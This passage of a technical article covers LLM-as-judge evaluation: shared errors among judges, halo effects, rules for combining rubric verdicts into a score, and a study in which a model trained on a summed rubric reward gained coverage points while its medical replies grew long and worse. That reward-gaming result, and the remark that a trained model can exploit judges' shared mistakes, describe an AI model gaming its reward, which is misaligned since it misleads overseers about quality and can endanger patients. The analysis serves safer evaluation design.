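Even unanimous agreement was weaker evidence than it seemed. All nine judges gave the same verdict on 319 pairs, and 9.1 per cent of those verdicts were wrong, compared with the roughly 0.02 per cent expected if the judges' errors were independent. Many of the sentence pairs are ambiguous, so some verdicts counted as wrong may be reasonable readings. But even on the pairs where at least 80 per cent of people agreed, the nine judges were equivalent to only 2.7 independent ones.

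Choosing judges from different companies did little to help. The three pairs with the most similar errors all came from different companies, led by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro at 0.60. Keeping only the best judge from each family lowered the effective number to 1.9, because the best judges tended to fail on the same hard cases. Asking the judges to reason step by step also lowered it to 1.9. More sophisticated voting didn't help much either. The stable methods Kohli tried, such as giving more weight to accurate judges, closed at most 11 per cent of the gap between the actual vote and an independent one. *From Many Voices to One* proposes a method for separating true quality from correlations between judges and from shared influences such as length. Kohli expects it to face the same limit but didn't test it.

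Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) had already found shared errors on a larger scale. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with 33 per cent for random choice. Some agreement above chance is to be expected, because some wrong options are more tempting than others, but a shared mistake harms a panel of evaluators just as much when the wrong option was tempting.

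Models from the same company made more similar errors, and so did more accurate models, even those from different companies. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to mark another's, the judging model accepted wrong answers that matched its own, and so overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than itself.

Simple agreement is a poor measure of such similarity, because good models agree often just by being right. Two independent models that are each right 90 per cent of the time will be both right or both wrong on 82 per cent of questions. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, therefore used a measure of the form

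κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp),

where c_obs is the observed agreement and c_exp is the agreement expected from independent models with the same accuracies. Their version also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and takes account of how much probability each model gave to each option. Across 130 models, similarity rose with accuracy.

In a further test, Goel and colleagues found that all nine judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after allowing for differences in accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71 per cent of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B and 67 per cent of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model was more accurate. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, it was right 51 per cent of the time and the smaller Qwen model 41 per cent. If the hospital's chatbot and its evaluators run on related models,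 the evaluators may therefore be too lenient.

Models also share errors in law and forecasting. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. A vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model, although at least one model was right on 98.4 per cent. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, so the three models were equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters. The paper cites typical correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

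### Different designs, same mistakes

All of these studies compared general language models, which developers build in similar ways. An evaluator with a different design might make different mistakes. Rao and Callison-Burch tested this on nine datasets, using two decision models that return only probabilities (Jev and Decider) and three general models that reason before they answer (GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash). Two of the datasets had pass/fail checks, on chemistry answers and on a chatbot's replies about health. The other seven mostly used graded scales and covered learners' essays, dialogues, assistants' replies and answers to everyday questions.

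Jev was far cheaper than the general models and much faster. It judged all 5,003 cases in 29 seconds, while the general models took between 14 and 105 minutes with one check per call. The speed gap would probably have been larger under equal conditions, because the general models had two to four times as many requests running at once on the graded datasets.

Despite their different designs, the judges agreed with each other more than with the human labels on every graded dataset. On the learners' essays, for example, agreement among Jev and the three general models averaged 0.38, while their agreement with the labels averaged 0.18, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

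Rao and Callison-Burch then took each decision model's twelve most confident errors from each graded dataset, 84 in all, and counted how often the general models gave the same wrong answer. Some repetition would happen anyway. If every judge is harsh, for instance, they will often give the same low mark. The researchers therefore calculated how often each general model gave that wrong answer to other outputs with the same check and the same human label. The results, in per cent, were:

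| General models | Repeated Jev's errors | Expected | Repeated Decider's errors | Expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One check per call | 96.0 | 50.3 | 86.5 | 47.9 |
| Whole list of checks per call | 96.8 | 50.7 | 88.1 | 48.9 |
| More expensive models, one check per call | 94.8 | 52.0 | 79.8 | 47.8 |

These are small samples of extreme cases, and many of them were debatable. Where several people had rated an output, they disagreed on 62 of Jev's 72 confident errors. But the general models also repeated Jev's errors more often than expected on every graded dataset when all of its errors were counted, not just the most confident ones. Decider's errors on the learners' essays were an exception. The general models got all of those cases wrong too, but they didn't repeat Decider's exact marks more often than expected.

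The remedy for shared errors depends on their cause. Human raters may have followed conventions that the checks never stated, in which case clearer checks with examples could correct every judge at once. Or the judges may have learned the same mistakes from similar training data, which better wording might not fix. For example, Decider's developers used a close relative of GPT-5.6 Luna to label some of Decider's training examples. Rao and Callison-Burch couldn't distinguish between these explanations.

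Whatever the cause, combining the judges improved accuracy little. No vote was significantly more accurate than the best judge in it. A cascade from Jev to one of the three general models beat the best single judge by at most 2.7 points, even with thresholds chosen on the test data. Jev is therefore often a good, cheap replacement for a general model, but adding it to one improves accuracy little.

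### Halo and criteria that collapse together

One judge's verdicts on different checks can also share errors because of the halo effect. If a reply seems confident and well written, that impression alone may lead to favourable verdicts on accuracy, completeness and tone.

Halo is difficult to measure because many qualities do go together. A student with good grammar often organises an essay well too, so a high correlation between the two marks may be correct. Sunkavalli dealt with this in an audit, registering the hypotheses and methods before collecting any data. Twelve judges from four providers marked 977 Portuguese essays on five competencies, such as grammar and argument. A statistical model predicted each mark from the quality of the essay, the severity of the judge and the difficulty of the competency. Sunkavalli subtracted the predictions from the actual marks and correlated the differences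 across competencies. A positive correlation means that when a judge marks an essay higher than predicted on one competency, it tends to do so on the others.

The correlations averaged .26 across the twelve judges and ranged from .15 to .49 for individual judges. Without the subtraction, they ranged from .48 to .79, so most of the apparent overlap probably reflected real differences between essays.

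Whether this is worse than human halo is unclear. The registered analysis compared the judges with trained human raters of English essays, whose average was .15, and the judges looked worse. But the human raters had marked different essays on different criteria. Sunkavalli therefore had the judges mark two of the English sets on the same criteria as the human raters, and estimated everyone's halo together:

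| English essays | Language-model judges | The two human raters |
|---|---|---|
| Set 7 | .07 to .36 (median .19) | .36 and .47 |
| Set 8 | .27 to .58 (median .37) | .53 and .59 |

No judge showed a stronger halo effect than the more halo-prone human rater on either set. This comparison is fairer, but Sunkavalli added it only after seeing the registered result. The estimates also depend heavily on the method, since those for the same human raters ranged from .00 to .26 when analysed without the judges. Sunkavalli considers the question open.

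The audit gives clearer support for separate calls. Marking each competency in its own call cut median halo on the same essays from .31 to .16, and halo fell for five of the six judges tested. That helps if the hospital wants to know which quality is poor, but it doesn't guarantee more accurate verdicts.

In *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025) found much more overlap. Four judges compared models' answers to 500 difficult questions and rated them on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style in a single call. The rank correlation between most pairs of criteria was above 0.93, so one could predict the correctness rating very well from the style rating alone.

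But these are raw correlations, so they don't separate a halo effect from real differences between the models. The models ranged from OPT-125m, a tiny model from 2022, to GPT-4, and the weakest were probably worse on almost everything. The judges' instructions also encouraged overlap between the criteria. They described short answers as typically scoring higher on both correctness and conciseness, and they counted following instructions about style as part of correctness. When the judges rated the criteria in separate calls, the scores changed greatly but the ranking of the models stayed largely the same. The criteria may therefore have been poor at distinguishing between kinds of quality, whether or not the judges showed a halo effect.

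Some checks are redundant for one purpose but useful for another. In *BenGER* (Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2026), a judge scores solutions to German law exam cases on ten dimensions. Seven of these together rank the twelve AI systems exactly as all ten do, which is unsurprising because they carry 90 of the 100 points. The other three could still show a developer or a student what needs work.

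### Finding the overlap

To find both kinds of overlap, the hospital needs a few hundred replies that pharmacists have labelled on every check, including plenty of faulty ones. It should run every evaluator on every reply, since a router would leave gaps. It can then take three steps:

1. *Correlate the verdicts.* For each pair of checks, calculate the correlation between the evaluators' verdicts and between the pharmacists' labels. If both are high, the checks really do go together, and the hospital may be counting one quality twice. If only the evaluators' correlation is high, halo is a likely explanation.
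2. *Correlate the errors.* For each evaluator, write 1 where it disagrees with the pharmacists and 0 where it agrees, then correlate these lists. Do this separately for false passes and false fails, because an evaluator can be a good backup against one and a poor backup against the other.
3. *Drop one evaluator at a time.* Recalculate the system's decisions without it, and list the faults that the system no longer catches.

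For benchmarks with graded marks, Feuer and colleagues add a ratio from psychology. It divides the average correlation between the marks for criteria i and j by the typical correlation within each:

HTMT = r_ij / √(r_ii × r_jj).

Here r_ii is the average correlation between marks for the same criterion on different questions. A ratio near 1 means the two criteria are no more distinct than two questions about the same criterion, and researchers often treat a ratio above 0.85 as a sign of too much overlap.

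Suppose 200 labelled replies lack the bleeding warning, and two models each wrongly pass 20 of them on check 1. If their errors were independent, both would pass only about two of the same replies. If they both pass 12, the correlation between their errors is (0.06 − 0.01)/0.09, or 0.56, and the two models are equivalent to about 1.3 independent ones. This estimate is rough because each model made only 20 errors. Kohli's estimate settled after about 200 cases, but those judges were wrong on about a third of cases. More accurate evaluators need a larger sample.

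Dropping an evaluator can improve a panel. In Kohli's experiment, six of the nine removals raised the accuracy of the vote, and removing Gemini 2.5 Pro raised it by 1.3 points. But average accuracy can hide the fact that a panel no longer catches a rare, dangerous fault, so the hospital should also check the list of missed faults. It should also remove evaluators one at a time and repeat the test after each removal. If two evaluators are near duplicates, dropping either one will seem harmless because the other still catches the same faults, but dropping both could leave those faults uncaught.

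### When to keep a backup

A backup model can be worth adding to a critical check even if it shares many errors with the first. In the example above, one model alone lets 20 of the 200 faulty replies through. If the system fails a reply whenever either model fails it, only 12 get through. An independent backup would have reduced this to about two. Adding a backup also means that more good replies are failed. If each model wrongly fails 3 per cent of good replies, and rarely the same ones, staff would have to read almost 6 per cent of good replies. That may be reasonable for the bleeding warning, but not for tone.

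A much simpler evaluator may make a better backup than another model. A program could flag any reply that mentions ibuprofen but contains no form of the word "bleed". It would catch the reply about bruising that fooled both models. It would miss a reply that says ibuprofen doesn't cause bleeding, but a model evaluator should easily catch that. Independent backups matter even more when a model trains against its evaluators, because it can learn to exploit the mistakes they share.

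A second evaluator from another provider also helps protect against a model changing or disappearing. During Sunkavalli's audit, one provider withdrew a judge before it had marked the English essays. Moving from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 lowered the average mark on the same essays by 133 points out of 1,000. A sudden rise in disagreement between two evaluators could alert the hospital to such a change, though marking a fixed set of replies again is cheaper. In the audit, as few as 20 essays would usually have revealed four of the five changes between model versions.

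Overlapping checks can also serve as backups. If the evaluator for check 1 wrongly passes a reply that never mentions bleeding, checks 4 and 5 may still fail it, as long as their evaluator doesn't make the same mistake. The hospital can therefore keep all three verdicts in the report but group them in the score so that one omission doesn't count three times.

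## Combining the verdicts into one score

The aggregator turns the evaluators' verdicts into one score or decision. Two replies to the warfarin question show how much the rule for combining them matters. Reply A advises against ibuprofen unless a pharmacist agrees, suggests paracetamol, adds that naproxen "carries the same risk", and lists the signs of serious bleeding. It passes nine checks but fails check 1, the critical one, because it never says what the risk of ibuprofen is. Reply B fails checks 7 and 10 because it doesn't mention similar painkillers and runs to 230 words, but a pharmacist would probably rather send it because it warns that ibuprofen can cause bleeding.

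### Fixed rules

Dividing the usual *weighted sum* by the total weight gives a score between 0 and 1:

S = (w_1 J_1 + … + w_K J_K) / (w_1 + … + w_K),

where J_k is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. With equal weights, reply A scores 0.9 and reply B scores 0.8, so the more dangerous reply gets the higher score. This is *compensation*: points from easy checks make up for failing an important one.

Giving check 1 a heavier weight only partly solves the problem, even if the weight depends on the prompt, as in ArmoRM. If check 1 has weight w and the others have weight 1, reply A scores 9/(w + 9) and reply B scores (w + 7)/(w + 9), so B scores higher when w exceeds 2. But a reply that gives the warning and fails several other checks could still score below A. Every reply with the warning is sure to rank above every reply without it only if w exceeds 9, which gives check 1 more than half of the total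 weight.

A sum also gives credit to an empty reply. Such a reply makes no unsupported statements, doesn't alarm anyone and stays under 200 words, so it could pass checks 8, 9 and 10 and score 0.3. In *GDP.xlsx* (Garre, Mehta and Chen, 2026), a benchmark of workplace questions about spreadsheets, an empty response would meet 263 of the 791 criteria. The benchmark therefore ranks models by the share of attempts that meet every criterion, and every task has at least one criterion that an empty response fails.

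Their rule is *all-must-pass*, f = J_1 × J_2 × … × J_K. For pass/fail checks it gives the same result as the *minimum*, f = min(J_1, …, J_K), which scores a reply by its worst verdict. The two rules differ for graded scores, because a reply whose worst score is 0.6 gets 0.6 under the minimum but passes every check if the pass mark is 0.5. *A case study of evaluating AI agents on a neuroscience data-to-discovery pipeline* (2026) uses the worst criterion to decide whether an experiment passes, but reports an average across criteria as the score. Faustino points out that using the maximum would be dangerous, because one faulty judge that scores unsafe answers highly could approve them alone.

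Replies A and B both score 0 under all-must-pass. False fails also add up under this rule. If each of ten evaluators independently fails 3 per cent of good replies, the rule rejects 26 per cent of them. To reject fewer than 5 per cent, the hospital would need evaluators that each wrongly fail no more than about 0.5 per cent. Shared errors weaken a panel, but here they would reduce the number of good replies rejected. If all ten evaluators wrongly failed the same replies, the rule would reject only 3 per cent.

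A *veto* applies the strict rule only to the set C of critical checks and sums the rest as usual:

f = S × Π_{k ∈ C} J_k.

Reply A now scores 0 and reply B keeps its 0.8. *CARE* (2026) uses this formula in training, with a veto for checks designed to catch reward hacking. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) instead gives −1 for a fatal error such as a fabricated fact. This ranks a forecast based on invented facts below an honest one that earned no points, whereas a veto score of 0 would tie them.

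If each evaluator independently fails 3 per cent of good replies, the rules compare as follows:

| Rule | Reply A (no bleeding warning) | Reply B (two minor faults) | Good replies rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights, pass mark 0.8 | 0.9, pass | 0.8, pass | 0.3% |
| Minimum or all-must-pass | 0, fail | 0, fail | 26% |
| Veto by check 1, then pass mark 0.8 | 0, fail | 0.8, pass | 3.2% |

None of these rules can correct a false pass on check 1. If the evaluator wrongly passes reply A on that check, the reply scores a perfect 1 under all of them.

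### How strict to be

Several benchmarks for AI agents use strict rules, and their results show that such rules can hide what the agents did well. *ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 100 everyday tasks and used all-must-pass for the 90 tasks with rubrics. One task was to choose a restaurant that suited every guest and name the files that supported the choice. Of 531 attempts, 522 chose the right restaurant, but only 152 passed all nine checks. Another 331 failed only because they didn't name the required files, and they got the same grade as an attempt that recommended a closed restaurant. These were real failures, because the user had asked for the files, but the 29 per cent pass rate doesn't show that the agents almost always chose the right restaurant.

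*sudo L7* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, applies the strict rule only to "crux" and critical criteria. It also has a separate score that gives partial credit and weights each fault by its severity.

Another compromise combines a pass mark with a floor. In *EverydayBench* (2026), a task passes if its overall score is at least 85 per cent and no part of the rubric scores below 3. The pass rate was 54 per cent with a pass mark of 75, 32 per cent with 85 and 7 per cent with 95, but the order of the agents changed little, at least between 75 and 90. Removing the floor let only five more runs pass, because a run with a very low score on one part rarely reached 85 per cent overall. The floor matters more in the hospital's case, because check 1 is only a tenth of the total under equal weights, so a reply can fail it and still reach 90 per cent.

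A veto can also allow for partly met requirements. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer questions about images, using rubrics that separate essential criteria from additional ones. An answer gets 0 if any essential criterion scores below 0.5 or if two or more score below 1, so it can partly miss one essential criterion without being vetoed. Models trained with the whole system scored 0.8 to 1.7 points higher on average than models trained with the usual reward for a correct final answer. The two systems differed in many other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the veto.

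Some checks make sense only if the reply passes another one. Reply A gets a point for saying that naproxen carries the same risk, although it never told the patient what the risk was. Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*, address this by mapping which checks depend on which. Let p_i be the evaluator's estimate of the probability that the reply meets check i. If check i depends on check j, its adjusted value is

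q_i = p_i [q_j + (1 − q_j)λ],

where λ is the share of the credit that remains when the reply fails check j. Lv and colleagues set λ to 0.6 for a weak dependency and 0.2 for a strong one. Suppose reply A has p_7 = 0.9 and q_1 = 0.1, and check 7 depends strongly on check 1. Its credit for check 7 then falls from 0.9 to about 0.25.

They trained a small model with this soft rule, with a plain sum, and with a hard rule that removes all credit for a check when the reply fails the one it depends on. On 500 health conversations, the model scored 62.9 with the soft rule, 56.7 with the plain sum and 54.6 with the hard rule. The three rules ranked in the same order with a second model. Lv and colleagues think the hard rule did worst because the evaluators make mistakes. When an evaluator wrongly fails a reply on one check, the hard rule also removes the credit for every check that depends on it. On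 cases that people had labelled, the hard rule kept 23 per cent of the credit that replies deserved on dependent checks, while the soft rule kept 65 per cent.

This also suggests caution about vetoes, but it doesn't test them directly, because the hard rule removed credit only for dependent checks and left the rest of the score unchanged. The evaluator in training also had only 8 billion parameters. A veto needs an evaluator that rarely rejects good replies, which is another reason to use a strong evaluator for check 1.

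### Equal weights and unequal influence

Graded scores raise a further problem, because evaluators use their scales differently. Suppose the evaluator for check 1 gives 0.95 to replies with the warning and 0.05 to replies without it, while the evaluator for tone gives 0.6 to calm replies and 0.4 to alarming ones. The gap is 0.9 for the warning and 0.2 for tone, so with equal weights the warning counts 4.5 times as much. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, call this gap the reward gain:

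Δ_k = E[score on check k | the answer meets it] − E[score on check k | the answer doesn't].

The effective weight of a check is then w_k Δ_k.

Fan and colleagues tried to correct this by using the true labels to rescale the scores so that every gap was the same, but the ranking got worse. When they sorted the answers in each group by total score, rescaling reduced the share of groups in the right order from 75.3 to 70.3 per cent on one dataset. One reason is that dividing by a small gap also magnifies the evaluator's errors. If the tone evaluator has a small gap because its verdicts are often uncertain, giving it less influence may be better.

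Converting the scores to pass or fail before adding them worsened the rankings much more. Only 31.4 per cent of the groups were then in the right order, partly because so many answers tied. Fan and colleagues got the best results by keeping the graded scores but limiting how much any one check could add to the difference between two answers.

The minimum is even more sensitive to differences in scale. If the tone evaluator never gives more than 0.6, its score will be the lowest for almost every good reply, and the other nine checks will hardly affect the result.

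### Learning the rule from ratings

A developer can collect ratings of whole answers and fit f to them instead of choosing the weights. Sprejer, Avalos and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System* with ten language models as judges, each using a rubric to score one quality from 0 to 4. The qualities were truthfulness, harmlessness, helpfulness, honesty, explanatory depth, instruction following, clarity, conciseness, logical consistency and creativity. The judges scored 2,000 answers from UltraFeedback, a public collection of prompts and models' answers.

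To simulate people's ratings, Sprejer and colleagues wrote 14 personas, including a child, a professor and a chief executive, and had a language model rate each answer from 0 to 10 as one randomly chosen persona might. They fitted f on 80 per cent of the answers and tested it on the rest.

They tried two kinds of learned function. A *generalised additive model* adds up ten smooth curves, one for each judge:

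f = s_1(J_1) + s_2(J_2) + … + s_10(J_10).

It can learn, for example, that a rise in truthfulness from 1 to 2 matters more than a rise from 3 to 4, and anyone can plot the curves to see what it has learned. A small neural network can also learn interactions between judges' scores, such as clarity counting for more when an answer is true.

The measure of success was R² = 1 − Σ(y_i − ŷ_i)² / Σ(y_i − ȳ)², where y_i is the persona's rating, ŷ_i is the prediction and ȳ is the average rating. Perfect predictions score 1, and always predicting the average scores 0.

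| Rule | R² |
|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.578 |
| Additive model | 0.575 |
| Linear regression | 0.544 |
| Mean of the ten judges, rescaled to 0–10 | 0.498 |
| Best single judge, rescaled to 0–10 | 0.353 |

The neural network was hardly better than the additive model, so a developer who wants a rule they can inspect loses almost no performance by choosing the additive model. Linear regression achieved more than half of the network's improvement over the mean. The best single judge scored only one quality, so its result is less informative than it looks. Sprejer and colleagues didn't test a judge that gave an overall verdict, and they acknowledge that a powerful single evaluator might narrow the gap.

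The choice of ratings mattered more than the choice of function. The additive model's R² rose from 0.575 to 0.695 when it predicted the average rating of all 14 personas instead of the rating of one chosen at random. The function's inputs don't show whether a child or a professor rated an answer, so it can't predict how their ratings differ. For single personas, R² ranged from 0.442 for the child to 0.693 for a student. A hospital that fits a rule to mixed ratings from patients and pharmacists would probably have the same problem.

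### What rescaling explains

Learning to combine the scores looked far more valuable in an earlier version of this experiment, a hackathon project that Faustino describes. There, the plain mean of ten judges' scores had an R² of 0.24, compared with 0.57 for a neural network and 0.56 for an additive model. The gap narrowed in the later study because the mean's R² roughly doubled, while the learned functions hardly improved.

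The likely explanation is that the first project didn't rescale the mean. R² penalises a prediction on the wrong scale even if it puts the answers in the right order. Suppose three answers have ratings of 2, 6 and 10, and the judges' averages are 0.8, 2.4 and 4. The order is perfect, but R² is about −0.6. Multiplying the averages by 2.5 raises it to 1. Learned functions make such adjustments automatically, which gave them an advantage over the unscaled mean that was unrelated to how they weighted the qualities.

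Rescaling may not explain the whole difference, because the data changed too. The hackathon used 10,000 answers, eight personas and a somewhat different set of judges. But the learned functions scored almost the same both times, so the later data were probably not much easier to predict. When the mean is properly scaled, the learned functions' advantage over it shrinks from 0.33 to 0.08.

### Distorted judges and bad ratings

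Sprejer and colleagues also distorted the judges' scores without changing the order of the answers. They made the scores too harsh, too generous or too close to the middle, or shifted them all up or down. The R² of the simple mean fell by up to 40 per cent, while the learned functions stayed fairly stable. According to the researchers, this is because a learned function corrects each judge's scale during fitting. That would only help with distortions present at the time. If a provider updates a judge later, the hospital would have to fit the function again.

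Bad ratings in the data used to fit the functions did more harm than bad judges. The researchers replaced some of the personas with versions that gave noisy or biased ratings, then fitted the functions to the results. Random noise did little damage, with R² staying above 0.50 when 30 per cent of the personas were affected. R² fell below 0.40 when half of the personas rated consistently too high or too low, or avoided the ends of the scale. Averaging can remove random errors, but a function fitted to consistently biased ratings learns the bias.

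A more serious problem for a hospital is that the learned function made little use of the harmlessness judge. Across 20 fits of the additive model, truthfulness, instruction following, clarity, conciseness and logical consistency were consistently among the most important judges, while honesty, harmlessness and explanatory depth contributed least. Similarly, the hackathon version's predictions rose steadily with the scores for relevance, reasoning and style, but barely changed, or changed erratically, with those for harmlessness, privacy and bias.

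The personas may still have cared about harm. If few of the answers were harmful, the harmlessness scores would have varied too little to explain much of the variation in ratings. A function fitted to the hospital's ordinary replies could likewise give little or no weight to check 1, because most of those replies give the warning. The hospital should therefore keep the veto outside the learned function. Faustino similarly suggests adding a fixed threshold rule on top of the learned function to make it safer.

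These figures all measure agreement with a language model's predictions of what a child or a professor would like. The judges were also language models, which often share errors, so shared errors may account for some of the agreement. Sprejer and colleagues didn't check the ratings against those of real people.

Combining judges also doesn't always beat using one, even when they score the same qualities. In *EvoLM* (2026), a model trained with one judge scored 69.3 per cent, while models trained with combinations of judges scored 66.2 to 67.7 per cent. According to the paper, averaging in particular mixes up the order of answers when judges use their scales differently. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), Liu, Harrington and colleagues also found that training with a plain average didn't beat training with the best single judge. They did better by giving more weight to confident judges and skipping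 answers on which the judges strongly disagreed.

### What a summed reward teaches

Compensation does more harm when a model trains on the score. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, on medical questions that each had about 30 checks. Another model judged every check, and the reward was the weighted sum of the verdicts.

The researchers evaluated the trained model on HealthBench, a set of health conversations with criteria written by physicians. *Coverage* is the score on each conversation's detailed criteria, which resemble the checks used in training. *Appropriateness* is the score on a separate set of criteria that physicians agreed on, such as whether a reply states clearly that the patient needs emergency care. They kept this second set out of training.

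Across three training runs, average coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. A team that looked only at coverage would have seen an improvement. Replies also became four times as long. When a user wrote "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with 10,890 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria. One criterion was that the advice to seek emergency care not be so wordy that it distracts the user.

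The reward formula makes this behaviour profitable. Let p_i be the probability that the model's reply passes check i. Under a weighted sum, raising p_i increases the expected reward at the rate

w_i / Σ_j w_j.

The amount that passing a check adds to the score doesn't depend on how hard the check is, or on whether the reply gets anything else right. Recognising an emergency takes medical reasoning, while reminding a patient to drink water is easy. If both checks have the same weight, the reminder adds as much to the score as recognising the emergency.

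### Groups and failure clauses

The researchers' method, ProRubric, divides each checklist into two to five groups, such as recognising an emergency or explaining the likely causes. A group earns its total weight, W_k, only if the reply meets every check in it. If the checks are independent, raising p_i now increases the expected reward at the rate

(W_k / Σ_l W_l) × Π_{j ≠ i} p_j,

where the product covers the other checks in the same group. The reward for one check therefore depends on how likely the reply is to pass the rest of its group.

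Suppose the hospital groups checks 1, 4 and 5, which all concern bleeding and together carry 0.3 of the weight. If the model passes checks 4 and 5 with probability 0.9 each, the rate for check 1 is 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.243, more than twice the 0.1 under a sum. If the model passes checks 4 and 5 with probability 0.2 each, the rate is only 0.012. Improving on one check therefore raises the score much more when the model already usually passes the others in the group.

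Grouping checks can't penalise faults that none of them mention, such as recommending an unnecessary and risky test. ProRubric therefore adds a *failure clause* to each group, naming a fault that makes the reply fail the whole group whatever else it contains. For a question about neck and abdominal pain after a car accident, ProRubric turned the original rubric's 32 checks into four groups. A reply fails the group on recognising an emergency if it doesn't recommend urgent medical evaluation. A language model writes the groups and clauses once, before training. The judge then reads each group's description and gives one verdict per group, so no formula combines the separate checks.

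The researchers tested the incentives before training any model. They edited the untrained model's answers to 300 medical questions and measured how much each reward changed:

| Edit | Summed reward | Same checks, grouped | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name a specific item from the checklist without explaining it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
| Add an unnecessary high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
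| Delete the key advice | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |
| Paraphrase the answer | +1.1 | +1.1 | +1.0 |

Under the summed reward, an answer that dropped its key advice and named one more item would score much higher. Grouping removes the reward for naming items, and the failure clauses penalize the unnecessary test. But even under ProRubric, deleting the key advice lowers the score by little more than a harmless paraphrase changes it.

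A developer can run this kind of test on any reward in advance. For example, the hospital could delete the bleeding warning from a few hundred good replies and check whether this lowers the score more than paraphrasing them does.

### How much regrouping recovered

The researchers then trained models with different versions of the reward. The results for the 4-billion-parameter model were:

| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
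|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, with critical checks counting three times as much | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Weighted sum, with half the maximum length | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Same checks, grouped | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same checks, one overall score | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric without most failure clauses | 34.5 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |

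Regrouping the checks without changing their wording recovered 8.9 of the 28.1 points that the weighted sum had lost, about a third. Neither heavier weights on critical checks nor shorter replies helped. The training questions didn't cause the loss either, since a model that only imitated good answers from the same collection reached 66.3 for appropriateness. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* had attributed a similar fall in quality to faults that the rubrics didn't mention. The ProRubric experiment shows that the rule for combining the checks can cause much of the fall by itself.

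One overall score from a judge that read the whole checklist did as well as ProRubric. Giving partial credit for each group also made almost no difference, with a result of 36.3, so the researchers don't claim that groups have to be scored all-or-nothing. None of the better rewards gives separate credit for each check.

ProRubric also recovered only 38 per cent of the loss. It still adds together the rewards for its groups, so a model can gain by adding material. Replies averaged 9,800 characters after training with ProRubric, compared with 3,000 before. With a larger model, appropriateness was 62.5 before training, 29.5 after training on the sum and 45.8 after training with ProRubric.

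Grouping can't replace a veto either. Suppose the hospital puts checks 1, 4 and 5 in one group, checks 2, 3, 6 and 7 in another, and checks 8, 9 and 10 in a third. Reply A fails only the bleeding group and scores 0.7. Reply B's two minor faults are in different groups, so it scores 0.3, and grouping makes the error from summing worse for these two replies.

The effect also depends on the subject. Under the summed reward, a separate measure of appropriateness fell in science and dialogue as well as medicine, but rose by 16 points in writing. In science, grouping the original checks helped much less than using ProRubric's rewritten groups. Extra material is a fault when a parent needs to know whether to call an ambulance, but a researcher may want it, and on questions that call for a broad survey of research, ProRubric covered slightly less than the summed reward did.

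A language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, measured both coverage and appropriateness. It agreed with physicians' labels almost as well as the physicians agreed with each other (0.62 compared with 0.65). Two judges that saw no rubric also preferred the untrained model to the one trained on the sum, in 66 and 94 per cent of the pairs where they had a clear preference. One of these judges usually preferred the model trained with ProRubric to the untrained model, but the other preferred the untrained model in 80 per cent of pairs. There is therefore good evidence that training on the sum makes the model worse, but it is uncertain whether ProRubric improves on the untrained model.

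### Rules for ranking, release and training

For ranking models or versions of a chatbot, a weighted sum is usually a good choice because it uses all the verdicts and gives partial credit. Ten equally weighted pass/fail checks allow only eleven different scores, so scoring the checks on a scale helps separate close competitors. The pass rate is worth reporting alongside the average. In *EverydayBench*, one agent came seventeenth by average score but eighth by pass rate, because it fully completed more tasks than its average suggested. If the hospital has many ratings from real patients and staff, a learned function may predict their preferences somewhat better than a sum.

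To decide *whether to send a reply*, the hospital needs a veto for check 1 and a pass mark for the other checks. It should refer vetoed replies to staff instead of discarding them, since the veto would block about 3 per cent of good replies.

The decision to release a new version needs a separate limit on critical failures, because averaging also lets good results on some replies offset failures on others. Suppose a new version passes each of the nine other checks 2 percentage points more often but leaves out the bleeding warning in an extra 5 per cent of replies. Its average score under equal weights rises by 0.013, even though it is more dangerous.

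For training, a plain sum is the riskiest choice, but a very strict rule can leave the model with nothing to learn from. Common training methods generate several answers to the same question and reward those that score above the group's average. If every answer scores 0, the model gets no indication of which was better. ProRubric reports that with all the checks in one group, every answer received the same reward in about two thirds of the sets of answers, and coverage was lower than with several groups.

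A few groups of related checks, or one overall score based on the whole checklist, avoid both extremes. When one check depends on another, the results from Lv and colleagues favour reducing the dependent check's credit gradually. The hospital could add a veto for check 1 once the model sometimes passes it. It should also keep some of the pharmacists' criteria out of the reward, because the summed score in the ProRubric experiment kept rising while the replies got worse.

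## Comparing the system with a single judge

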